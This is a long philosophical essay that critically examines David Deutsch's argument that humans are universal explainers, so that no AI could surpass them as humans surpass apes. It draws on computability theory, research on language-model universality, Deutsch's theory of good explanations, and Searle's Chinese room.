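# Are Humans Universal Explainers? The Argument That No Mind Could Surpass Us as We Surpass Apes

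## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Writers on artificial intelligence often say that a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. The comparison covers both understanding and power. In the version given in The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity*, chimpanzees can never understand trigonometry, and some secrets of the universe might be beyond humans in the same way. Chimpanzees also have no say in human decisions that affect them, such as how much forest to leave them.

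The universal-explainer argument is meant to show that no AI could ever surpass humans as humans surpass apes. The term comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation. A universal explainer is a being that can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand, and Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers. On this view, an AI might be faster or better informed than a human, but it could not have ideas that humans are unable to grasp. Some people expect the argument to be tested soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended a forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

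Deutsch was not the first to have this idea. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas the parts of a machine need a special arrangement for each thing they do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared minds to atomic piles. Most are too small to sustain a reaction, but a few are "super-critical", so that a single idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too. The novelist Greg Egan said in a 2008 interview, published as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs.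 Deutsch then made the idea central to his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, whose theme Barnum (2012) described in a review as the universality and unlimited problem-solving ability of reason in search of explanations.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Deutsch has given the argument in several places, in somewhat different forms. Laid out in steps, it comes to this:

1. A human with paper can run any program that any mind could run.
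2. Whatever can run any program can understand any explanation.
3. There is one method of creating knowledge, and humans have it.
4. The remaining differences are speed and memory, and humans can add both to themselves.

*Conclusion A.* No mind could exceed humans in range, that is, in what it could understand given unlimited time and memory.

*Conclusion B.* AI could not dominate humans as humans dominate apes.

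The most compact version comes from Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. All thinking is computation, and any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. So human brains can think whatever an AGI can think, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can even out. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Deutsch uses it for a program that creates explanations as people do, and regards any such program as a person.)

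Premise 1 rests on a well-established result about computers. A person with a pencil, a list of rules and enough paper can carry out every step that a machine carries out, one symbol at a time. Applying this result to minds requires the further assumption that a mind is a program, and anyone who thinks there is more to a mind than computation will reject it. Deutsch has a reply to one form of this doubt. In *David Deutsch*, an interview that long predates the 2030 forecast, Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch brought up the idea that some kinds of thought, such as love or mathematical insight, need a special piece of brain. He answered that this piece would still be tissue that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it, and a person born without it could have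 the device fitted.

Premise 2 makes sense only as a claim about capacity: a universal computer could understand any explanation if it ran the right program. Without that qualification it would sound plainly false, because, as Deutsch likes to point out, the chip in a washing machine is a universal computer, and a washing machine understands nothing. Deutsch accepts this qualification. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, the psychologist Pinker remarked that engineers will not get to AGI just by building a universal machine, and Deutsch agreed. Deutsch said that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge. One can program it to speak any language, but it comes with next to nothing built in, and somebody has to create the knowledge that goes into the program.

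The argument needs premise 3 because, to understand everything that an AI could, humans must be able to create or learn the necessary programs as well as run them. Deutsch draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at ideas, test them and argue against them, and keep the survivors for the time being. In Deutsch's reading, Popper's argument implies that every thinking entity, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally this way. An AGI would then have no better method that humans lack. The word "fundamentally" is an important qualifier, since two minds may both guess and criticise while one of them guesses far better.

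Premise 4 deals with the remaining differences, such as speed. Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast. Patel disputed that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Premise 4 also makes it unclear who the "humans" in conclusion A are. A participant in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepted that a future self, with new hardware slowly and seamlessly joined to the brain, could come to understand anything. That future self might still be unable to explain it to the present one. Conclusion A is much more striking if a person needs only the notebook of premise 1 than if they need the rebuilt brain of premise 4.

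Deutsch also reaches conclusion A by a second route, which does not go through the four premises in order. It is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch's reply, from *The Beginning of Infinity*, is quoted at length in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If humans lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no machine could supply what is missing, then Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch likens to believing in gods. This second step seems too quick. Rees said only that humans might not be able to grasp the explanation, and that amounts to saying there is none only if humans are already universal explainers. Scientific American's *Is David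 Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees because natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That shows why a limit would be unsurprising, but not that one exists.

Conclusion B goes further than A, and some people accept it. *Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* describes how a reader who had for years considered superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity gave up that view largely because of Deutsch's work. Deutsch's own position is more guarded. He calls it a fallacy that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, and he rejects the picture of humans as insects beside them. But he also writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and his remedy is to give them full rights and raise them as members of an open society. Conclusion B does not follow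 from A alone, since peoples throughout history have conquered and enslaved others who were able to understand just as much. Getting from A to B requires assuming that humans dominate apes *because* of the difference in range, that no other kind of difference could have the same effect, and that humans gain the extra speed and memory of premise 4 before a rival has made use of its own.

By "humans" Deutsch means nearly everybody. Patel cited a literacy survey in which, by his account, 21 to 24 per cent of American adults could not perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could if they took on enough of the culture it belongs to, and that only brain damage or something like it sets a hardware limit. (Turing's pile analogy fits badly here, since Turing thought that most human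 minds were *below* critical size.) Deutsch uses "mind" more narrowly, so the argument covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. He separates AGIs, which think, from mere AIs, which carry out a task that somebody set them. When Patel asked about a program that learns from financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars, Deutsch answered that the value would come from the owner's idea, not the program. That may be right, but the program would still have made the money, and the four premises don't cover a system that is powerful without thinking in Deutsch's sense.

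### Range and competence

Most of the disagreement is about two different things that people ordinarily call "intelligence". A mind's *range* is everything it could understand or compute with unlimited time and memory. Its *resource-bounded competence*, or competence for short, is what it can do with the time, memory and data it has.

Suppose a person has an exact copy who thinks a thousand times faster. Both have the same knowledge, the same habits of thought and as much paper as they want. The original could work out anything the copy does by taking the same steps, so their range is identical. But if both have one day to solve a problem, the copy can do a thousand days of thinking, or about two years and nine months. If the copy spends a year on research, the original would need a thousand years to do the same work and would die long before finishing. Range is deliberately defined without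 regard to speed. Deutsch does the same when he says that human brains can run any program. He immediately acknowledges that people die and that nobody could finish some route-planning problems in the age of the universe, but he sets both facts aside as limits of speed and memory.

The original and the copy differ by a *quantitative gap*, a difference in speed, memory, number of copies or skill between minds with the same range. A *qualitative gap* is a difference in range, meaning that one mind can understand things the other never could, however long it had. Rees's chimpanzee is meant as an example, since nobody thinks it could learn quantum theory even with ten thousand more years of lessons. Conclusion A is that there is no qualitative gap with humans on the lower side. It sets no limit on quantitative gaps, which need not be small. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson imagines a ten-thousand-fold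 speed-up and grants that humans could then understand history only by playing it back in extreme slow motion.

Differences in skill are also quantitative, but speed is a poor guide to them. A reader who commented on the *Interview with Greg Egan* gave the example of two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They run on the same hardware, so the theory of computation gives no reason to distinguish their machines, but Rybka plays about 400 Elo points better. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a lead of that size means winning roughly ten of every eleven points.

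Some critics reject the distinction itself. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that a finite mind can only entertain concepts that fit inside it, so a limit on quantity is in effect a limit on quality. The argument fails as an objection to the definitions, because the definition of range assumes unlimited memory. It is stronger as a question about whether unlimited memory on paper is equivalent to unlimited memory in the head. If some ideas can be understood only when held in mind all at once, more paper will not help, and a human with a notebook would still have a qualitative limit.

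### The threshold version

A shorter argument reaches much the same conclusion by starting from the difference between apes and humans. According to this argument, that enormous difference came from a single step, and no further step of that kind exists. The comparison between apes and humans is then misleading because it places chimpanzees, humans and AI on one rising scale, as though the gap between humans and AI must resemble the gap between apes and humans. If a creature either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it, as The Deep Dish describes Deutsch's view, then humans and any AI that can think have it, and apes do not.

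Deutsch holds this too, though with more hesitation than his followers sometimes show. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes another passage, in which he writes that the attributes of a person all seem to have arrived "in one jump to universality in humans". He also admits that we have little explanation of any of them and says there could conceivably be other levels of universality short of the full one. He adopts the single jump as a tentative assumption because he knows of no good argument against it.

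The threshold version makes two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that the step from ape to human was a single one, and evidence about brains, fossils and animal behaviour bears on it. The second is that no possible mind could be a further step above us. Facts about apes cannot settle this, because the step from ape to human shows only that such steps are possible. Aaronson's reason for expecting no further step comes from computing, where the most powerful machines can all simulate one another, so there is no higher level to reach. But this reasoning relies on premises 1 and 2, so the threshold version is less independent of the longer argument than it first appears.

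Deutsch's remarks to Patel about apes sharpen the difficulty. He guessed that one could, in principle, give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to the neurons in its brain. An ape has far less memory than a human, but humans never use all of theirs at once. On this account, the two species differ in their programs rather than their hardware, which would help explain how a modest change in biology could have had such large effects. It would also mean that an ape has a brain good enough for science but never has a scientific thought, because it lacks the right program. Human brains might likewise be capable of running some program that no human has. The universality of the hardware doesn't exclude this possibility, since on Deutsch's account the ape's hardware was already nearly good enough. Only premise 3 can rule it out, and only if no better kind of program exists.

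## What computational universality proves about human minds

Premise 1, that a human with paper can run any program that any mind could run, rests on a theory older than electronic computers. Logicians wanted to know whether a routine procedure could determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a routine procedure, which Turing gave in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). At the time, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Turing described such a person working on squared paper and broke the work into steps simple enough for a machine to perform.

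### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

A Turing machine works on a long tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square left or right) and the state to enter next. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, give the example of a machine that swaps every 0 and 1. With simpler labels, its table has three lines:

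- In state A, on a 0: write 1, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, on a 1: write 0, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, on a blank: leave it blank, move right, enter state B, which means stop.

If the machine begins at the left end of 11001100, it takes nine steps, one for each digit and one for the blank, and leaves 00110011 behind.

The tape stands for the person's paper, and the state for what Turing called the person's "state of mind". He assumed that a person has only finitely many states of mind and can take in only so many symbols at once. He pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He thought the limit on states of mind mattered little, because a person can write more symbols on the tape instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

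The lines of a machine's table are symbols too, so they can be written on a tape. Turing used this to design a *universal* machine, U. Its tape holds the table of another machine M, followed by M's input x, and it produces the output M would have produced, so U(M; x) = M(x). It keeps a record of M's state and tape, finds the line of M's table that applies, updates the record, and repeats. Laptops and phones work on the same principle, so they can do a new job by running a new program, without new hardware.

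The *Church-Turing thesis* connects these machines to people. It is also named after the logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent result by a different route. As the philosopher Jack Copeland states it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. An effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person can carry it out with only paper and pencil, and needs no insight or ingenuity.

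Premise 1 requires the converse, that a person can carry out whatever a Turing machine does. This is the easy direction, since a machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions. In 1948 Turing wrote that a man with "paper, pencil, and rubber", if he is "subject to strict discipline", is "in effect a universal machine". In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) writes that some experts regard human-level intelligence as special because the Church-Turing thesis makes a human with infinite resources equivalent to a universal machine. But the equivalence covers only what people can do by rote, which requires patience and accuracy but not cleverness.

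Turing's proof also doesn't show that a universal machine could run any mind's program. He proved that his universal machine can match every other Turing machine, but not that it can match every physical device. Copeland complains that philosophers and psychologists have for decades credited him with proving both. Stronger machines are easy to describe on paper. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second and a quarter over its third, and so completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It could work out whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a principle that would rule such devices out. Copeland calls this a completely different claim from Turing's, and considers it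 an open empirical question whether physics permits a machine more powerful than Turing's.

This gap matters less for AI. Existing AI systems run on digital chips, and a Turing machine can reproduce everything those chips do. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum computer, though usually far more slowly. Premise 1 requires only the rival's mind to be a program, and an AI on a digital computer is one by construction. The human mind need not be a program, because a person could follow a list of rules with a pencil even if human thought were more than computation. Premise 1 therefore establishes that a person with enough paper and time could retrace, step by step, every calculation such an AI makes.

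### Why the paper matters

A *finite automaton* is a much simpler device. It reads a string of letters once from left to right and has a fixed number of states but nothing to write on. Its task here is to accept strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aabb, and to reject all others, such as aaabb.

Suppose the device has ten states and reads eleven strings, from one a up to eleven a's, starting afresh each time. Because it has only ten states, at least two of the strings must leave it in the same state, say those of four and nine a's. It then can't tell which of the two it has read, so if four b's follow, it must give the same answer in both cases. One of those answers is wrong, because four b's match four a's but not nine. More states only postpone the failure, because the same reasoning applies to a device with a million states and strings of up to a million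 and one a's.

Now suppose the device can move back and forth along the string and write on it. It crosses out an a, moves right until it finds a b, crosses that out, and returns for the next a. It accepts if every letter has a partner and rejects if any letter is left over. This takes only a few states and works for strings of any length, because the crossed-out letters record the count.

Under Turing's assumptions, a brain without paper is like the first device, and only a person with paper is universal. This is easy to miss, partly because the word "memory" has changed meaning. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* collects modern texts that describe the tape as the machine's memory, whereas Turing introduced it as "the analogue of paper" and justified his definitions by the fact that human memory is limited.

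How the notes are kept also matters. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, prove a related result about language models. A language model can attend to only a limited stretch of text at once, so a long task requires some method of choosing which text it sees next. If the system keeps replacing its older text with a short summary, it can compute no more than a finite automaton, a device with a fixed amount of memory. If it appends its output to the end of the text and works through the whole in order, it can use an amount of memory proportional to the length of the input. Some more elaborate methods make it universal. By the same reasoning, a person who keeps a one-page summary and throws away the old notes is still a finite automaton, however much paper they use.

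### Three statements of the argument

In the *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan says that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something "broadly similar" holds for minds, and that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", humans could come to grips with whatever a billion-year-old alien civilisation had to tell them. The floppy disks and the notebook serve the same purpose as a Turing machine's tape. Egan presents the step from computers to minds only as a suspicion, and the exception for real-time events matters to anyone facing a fast opponent.

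In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson argues that "there is a ceiling to computational expressive power". No kind of machine outclasses Turing machines by as much as they outclass finite automata, though extending the pattern upwards would lead one to expect it. He thinks people make the same extrapolation when they expect AIs to be as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Giving a finite automaton a tape it can write on makes some problems easy that were impossible for it at any speed, such as checking whether a string has as many a's as b's. Adding more tapes brings no comparable gain, because a machine with one tape can simulate a machine with many.

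Aaronson's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks the large gap between apes and us must mean that another is possible above us. It removes one reason for believing in a further gap, but it doesn't prove that there is none. A proof would have to show that the step from ape to human resembles the step from finite automaton to Turing machine, and Aaronson doesn't argue for that.

Deutsch gives the simplest version of this argument. In an interview with Patel, he divided his case into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that human brains are "Turing-complete", meaning universal, so a person's only hardware limits are speed and memory capacity.

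A brain by itself is not literally a universal computer, because its memory is finite, which makes it a finite automaton. Deutsch has a fair reply, which is that a laptop's memory is finite too. People still call laptops universal because their design lets anyone plug in more storage, and a person can likewise add memory by writing in another notebook. Even a small finite memory can also count very high. 300 on-off switches have about 10^90 possible settings, enough to count more a's than there are atoms in the observable universe.

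This finiteness matters more when comparing two minds. Aaronson's ceiling exists only for machines with unlimited tape. Any finite device can be surpassed by a larger one, as a device with twenty states can check longer strings than a device with ten. A person with a roomful of notebooks and an AI with a data centre are both finite, but the AI has far more memory. Deutsch would count this as a difference in memory, not range, and he would be right, since range by definition excludes memory. But then conclusion A equates only idealised minds with unlimited memory, and universality gives no reason to expect actual humans and AIs to be anywhere near equal.

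### How little it takes to be universal

Another objection is that universality, even if people with paper have it, is unimpressive because very simple systems have it too. In 2004 the mathematician Matthew Cook published a proof that a system called Rule 110 is universal. It consists of a row of cells, each on or off, which all update together. A cell goes off if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both off. Otherwise it goes on. With the right starting pattern, these rules are enough to run any program. There is also a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table of instructions needs at most thirty lines.

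Researchers have since used that small machine to show that language models are universal when given an external memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the same distinction as the example of the a's and b's. A language model that reads only a bounded stretch of text is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, to a memory it could read and write, and the combination could simulate the 15-state machine exactly. One weakness was that a separate program helped pass text between the model and the memory.

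Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed that weakness. They let the model read from the front of a long string and add its output to the end, so that the string served as the tape. They then translated the 15-state machine into 2,027 rules, each specifying what to add after reading a certain pair of symbols. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a single prompt and all randomness switched off, applied every rule correctly. Since the rules cover every case that can arise, this amounts to a proof that the system is universal. For a few pairs the model has to add two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system would not be universal.

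*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reports that language models are universal even before training, when their internal settings are random numbers and their output is gibberish. The researchers kept the networks random and trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols of the rules into inputs for the network and translates its outputs back. Above a certain minimum size, several kinds of network then applied all the rules (1,857 in this version) correctly. The codebook's training accounts for part of this success, but the researchers still seem right to conclude that training a language model adds what they call programmability rather than universality. A model is programmable if people can easily find a prompt that produces the computation they want.

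Researchers disagree about whether a language model by itself is universal. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length if it stores its numbers to a fixed precision, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. With a memory and some simple tools, it becomes universal. Much of the disagreement is about where the model ends and its equipment begins, and the same question arises about people. Cui and colleagues observe that a system that can use a universal tool, such as Python, is universal no matter what model is inside it. The result would still hold if a person of very low intelligence replaced the model.

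A system can also be universal without computing reliably. Lima and colleagues asked four language models to simulate 116 randomly generated Turing machines, one step at a time. The best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right less than a quarter of the time from the sixtieth step onwards. Stronger models have since been released, and they may well stay accurate for longer. People make mistakes too, which is why Turing stipulated strict discipline for a person computing by hand.

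Being on the same computational level evidently allows for any difference in ability, however large. If universality takes so little, and nothing lies above it, then a superintelligence will be on the same level as us, as defenders of the argument say. But so will almost everything else, including an untrained network that produces gibberish and the row of blinking cells in Rule 110. A physicist differs from Rule 110 in something other than the power to run programs, since both have that power.

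### What an ape's brain could run

Deutsch's guess that rewiring an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect does more damage to the hardware half of his case than he seems to allow. (He added that the project would be highly immoral, because it would deliberately create a person inside deficient hardware.)

If the guess is right, apes and humans differ in their programs, which is nothing like the difference between a finite automaton and a Turing machine. Aaronson's ceiling then has no bearing on whether another step like the one from apes to humans is possible.

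If ape brains could not run human minds, then a brain needs more than computational universality to support a human mind, perhaps a certain size or kind of wiring. But a human brain might likewise lack something that another kind of mind needs. So whether or not ape brains could run human minds, the universality of human hardware does not rule out a similar gap between us and some other mind.

Deutsch's best reply is that humans can take in programs in a way that apes cannot. A human can learn long division from a textbook, but an ape would need brain surgery to acquire a human intellect. An ape cannot even do the clerk's job, because nobody can explain the rules to it. In Lewandowski and colleagues' terms, humans are programmable and apes are not, at least not by ordinary means. This difference is real and looks like a threshold, because a creature that can follow any written list of instructions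 needs no new ability to follow another one.

The reply works only if following a program on paper is as good as having it in one's head, and Deutsch's own example suggests a difference. The altered ape would think with its new program, as people think with theirs. A clerk who works through an AI's program with a pencil produces the AI's answers but still thinks with the same mind as before. Premise 1 implies that humans can do what the clerk does, but not that they could come to think as the AI does, since for some programs that might require the kind of rewiring the ape needed.

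## From running any program to understanding any explanation

Premise 2, that whatever can run any program can understand any explanation, goes beyond what Turing proved. His theory defines a routine procedure exactly, but it doesn't define understanding or explanation. The case for premise 2 rests mostly on the theory of explanation that Deutsch offers in *The Beginning of Infinity*, and less on facts about computers.

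### Good explanations and their reach

In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of his book, Deutsch (2011) defines an explanation as a statement about what is there, what it does, and how and why. Both good and bad explanations fit this definition. His main example of a bad explanation is a Greek myth about winter. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, and a marriage contract and a magic seed oblige her to return to him once a year. While she is with him, her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, grieves and makes the world cold.

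The myth is false, but Deutsch's main complaint is that almost any of its details could be replaced without loss. He makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and comes back every spring to take revenge. She fills Hades' caverns with cool air, which drives the hot air up into the human world and causes summer. This version fits the same observations, but the gods do nearly the opposite of what they do in the original.

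The myth that Demeter's grief causes winter is even testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, so anyone who knew that Australia has summer during Greece's winter could have refuted it. But a storyteller could reply that Demeter banishes warmth only from her own surroundings, which sends it south. Testing does little good when a story can be changed so easily to fit the results.

The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. The moon could not replace the sun in this explanation, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. If both hemispheres had turned out to have winter at the same time, defenders of the theory could not have adjusted it to fit. Deutsch calls such an explanation *hard to vary*, meaning that changing its details would stop it from explaining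 what it is supposed to explain. This is his test of a good explanation.

*The Worldview of David Deutsch*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that preferring theories that are hard to vary is just a rather subjective form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories. Other people who prize simplicity can at least measure it by the length of a computer program. Deutsch rejects the comparison with Occam because "Demeter did it" is very simple but easy to vary, since any other god would do as well. He seems right about that, but the charge of subjectivity stands because there is no agreed way to measure how hard a theory is to vary. This is a problem when people disagree about whether Deutsch's own claims pass the test.

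A good explanation often solves problems that its author never thought about. Deutsch calls this its *reach*. The Earth's tilted axis at first explained how the sun's height in the sky changes over the year. With a little knowledge of heat, it also explained the seasons, their absence in the tropics and the midnight sun near the poles. The same explanation applies to planets in galaxies that nobody will ever see.

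People cannot choose how far their explanations reach. Suppose an ancient Greek explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, but dislikes the prediction that the far south has its winter in June. The Greek decides that the theory is right about the known world and that everywhere else has winter at the same time. This fits everything the Greek has seen. But a tilted axis could not produce the same seasons everywhere, so the Greek has given up the only explanation of why winter comes at all, even at home.

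Reach lets people on one planet, with very patchy evidence, know what happens inside stars. But it is a property of explanations, and some have much more of it than others. Deutsch points out that even an excellent map of the Earth may contain no information about the surface of Mars. People also don't acquire a theory's reach by holding the theory. Einstein's theory of gravity applies in every galaxy, but a person who understands it may still be unable to understand something else that happens there.

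### Jumps to universality

Deutsch gets from explanations to the minds that create them by looking at other systems with unlimited scope. In chapter 6 of the book, he defines a *jump to universality* as what happens when a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything in some domain. His standard example is number systems, and *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, retells it. The ancient Greek system had a largest number it could express. Tally marks have no such limit, but writing a million takes a million strokes. The ten Hindu-Arabic digits can also express any whole number, and a million is only seven digits long.

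Alphabets made a similar jump. An alphabet can spell new words with its existing letters, while a script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each. A 2011 review on the website Fourmilab gives the genetic code as another example, since it can encode "both brewer's yeast and Beethoven". Computers made the jump when engineers stopped building a separate machine for each kind of calculation.

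According to Deutsch, a universal system must correct errors, which requires it to be digital, meaning made of separate units. *Book Review* gives the example of a friend with a thick accent. The listener matches each odd sound to the nearest familiar word and can pass the message on without the accent. If people copied the exact sounds, small errors would build up from speaker to speaker until nobody could understand the message. Without error correction, a long chain of reasoning would break down in the same way.

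Deutsch thinks the human mind made a jump of this kind in its ability to explain, and that this ability has no limits, according to The Deep Dish's summary of his view. The other jumps make this easier to believe, because they show that a modest change can turn a narrow system into an unlimited one. But each produced a system that is universal only within its own domain. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but one third needs a fraction bar or an endless decimal, and an alphabet cannot record a melody without further conventions.

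People can also check that the digits can represent every whole number. Every whole number comes from adding one to the number before, and the rule for adding one to a numeral always produces another numeral. For computation, there is a proof that Turing's universal machine can compute anything another Turing machine can. Nobody has a comparable proof for explanations, or a definition of "everything that can be explained" exact enough to allow one. Humans might have made a jump to universality in some large domain of explanations while other explanations lie outside it, as fractions lie outside the whole numbers.

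### A world partly closed to explanation

Deutsch's main reason for thinking that nothing lies outside human explanation is the argument he used against Rees, that a world partly closed to it would be no different from a world with gods in it. The argument draws on his theory of good explanations. He holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, and that denying this is "effectively the same as believing in the supernatural", like insisting that a conjuring trick is real magic. If only superhuman minds could understand part of the world, then as far as humans could tell, anything might be happening there, and any story about it would be as easy to vary as the myth of Persephone. Deutsch argues that people who accept such a realm had no good reason to give up the myth.

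Deutsch uses "supernatural" broadly. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked him whether superintelligent aliens might have created our universe as a simulation, and Deutsch rejected the idea along with all other supernatural explanations. Yet such aliens could be ordinary physical creatures in their own world. He seems to count anything as supernatural if it would permanently prevent us from finding the real explanation of our world.

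*Book Review* quotes in full a related argument about physical changes. Deutsch holds that every such change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If the laws allowed a change that no knowledge could ever bring about, that fact would itself be a regularity. It would therefore have an explanation, which would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. Learning is a physical change in a brain, so the argument should cover it too. Either the laws of nature forbid a person from understanding something, or there is a way for that person to come to understand it.

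This does not rule out limits on human understanding. As far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has ever learned trigonometry. That regularity presumably has a natural explanation in how chimpanzee brains work, and a limit on human brains could have the same kind of explanation. Deutsch could answer that the chimpanzee's limit isn't absolute, since he thinks someone with enough knowledge could rewire its brain. But that would show only that someone with enough knowledge could rewire human brains too, which Rees need not deny.

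Deutsch's argument works better as advice to disregard any claim that something is impossible unless it comes with an explanation of why. In the interview, Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch replied that no experiment could, because the view is a philosophical theory, but that each claim that some problem is insoluble is a bad explanation, since one can say of anything that it might be beyond us. He compared this to suggesting that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and would recite a script for the next few minutes.

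That is a good reason for a scientist to keep working on a hard problem, but it gives little support to conclusion A, that no mind could understand more than humans can. Even if nobody has a good argument for a limit, there may still be one.

### The Chinese room

Even if everything has an explanation, premise 2 still depends on a link between running a program and understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment about this link. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker, but the man doesn't understand the questions or his answers.

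Philosophers still dispute Searle's conclusion that running a program is never enough for understanding, but his smaller point, that the *man* doesn't understand Chinese, is much harder to dispute. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, used that point against Egan's claim that, with patience and a very large notebook, we could follow any alien. Gwern argued that a human who spent millions or billions of years working through a superintelligence's program by hand would still be in the position of the man in the room. In Egan's claim, "we" shifts unnoticed from meaning the person to meaning the person plus the notebook.

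Egan may have meant only that aliens would teach us and we would take notes. That is a reasonable hope, but his comparison between two computers does little to support it, because his old Amiga could run a newer computer's programs without understanding any of them.

Two of Deutsch's examples illustrate the gap between executing and understanding. In *The Reach of Explanations*, he considers a person who can predict from experience how a cups-and-balls trick will turn out but doesn't know how it works. This person cannot tell whether the trick could be done with lighted candles. Deutsch discusses the reverse case in *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024). Newton's theory of gravity contained a constant whose value Newton did not know, and Cavendish measured it much later. Deutsch holds that the explanation was the same before and after the measurement, so Newton understood gravity without having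 the number. A clerk who works through a superintelligence's calculations might be in the opposite position, having every number but understanding nothing.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would hold two minds, only one of which knows Chinese.

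Deutsch regards people as programs, so he presumably has to accept some version of this reply. It may well be right about machines, but it doesn't support premise 2, because it attributes the understanding to the superintelligence rather than to the person who runs it. That person would understand the superintelligence's ideas roughly as little as a computer chip understands a novel somebody is writing on it.

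### Creating explanations instead of running programs

Defenders of Deutsch have a better answer, which is that he never equated understanding with executing a program. If he had, he would not have needed the term "universal explainer" alongside "universal computer". In his view, people create explanations even when they learn from others. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Pinker described how small children learn to speak by working out what the people around them are trying to say. Deutsch remarked that the children are forming explanations, and Pinker agreed. A student who learns quantum theory would likewise have to rebuild it from hints in books and lectures. The man in the Chinese room creates no explanation, so his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence against Deutsch.

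This answer deals with the Chinese room, but it means the computational premise supports much less of the argument. Universality still rules out one kind of limit, where some thoughts need a special kind of brain tissue that no other hardware could imitate. It doesn't show whether the program people actually have, their way of guessing at ideas and improving them, could arrive at every explanation.

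Deutsch sometimes writes and speaks as if computational universality led straight to explanatory universality. He told Naval that people fail to accept the universality of explanation because they haven't even grasped the universality of computation, and imagine, for example, that aliens could have fundamentally better computers than ours. He went further in the dialogue with Pinker, saying that some program must amount to an AGI, and that an AGI is the most any program could be because nothing can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine.

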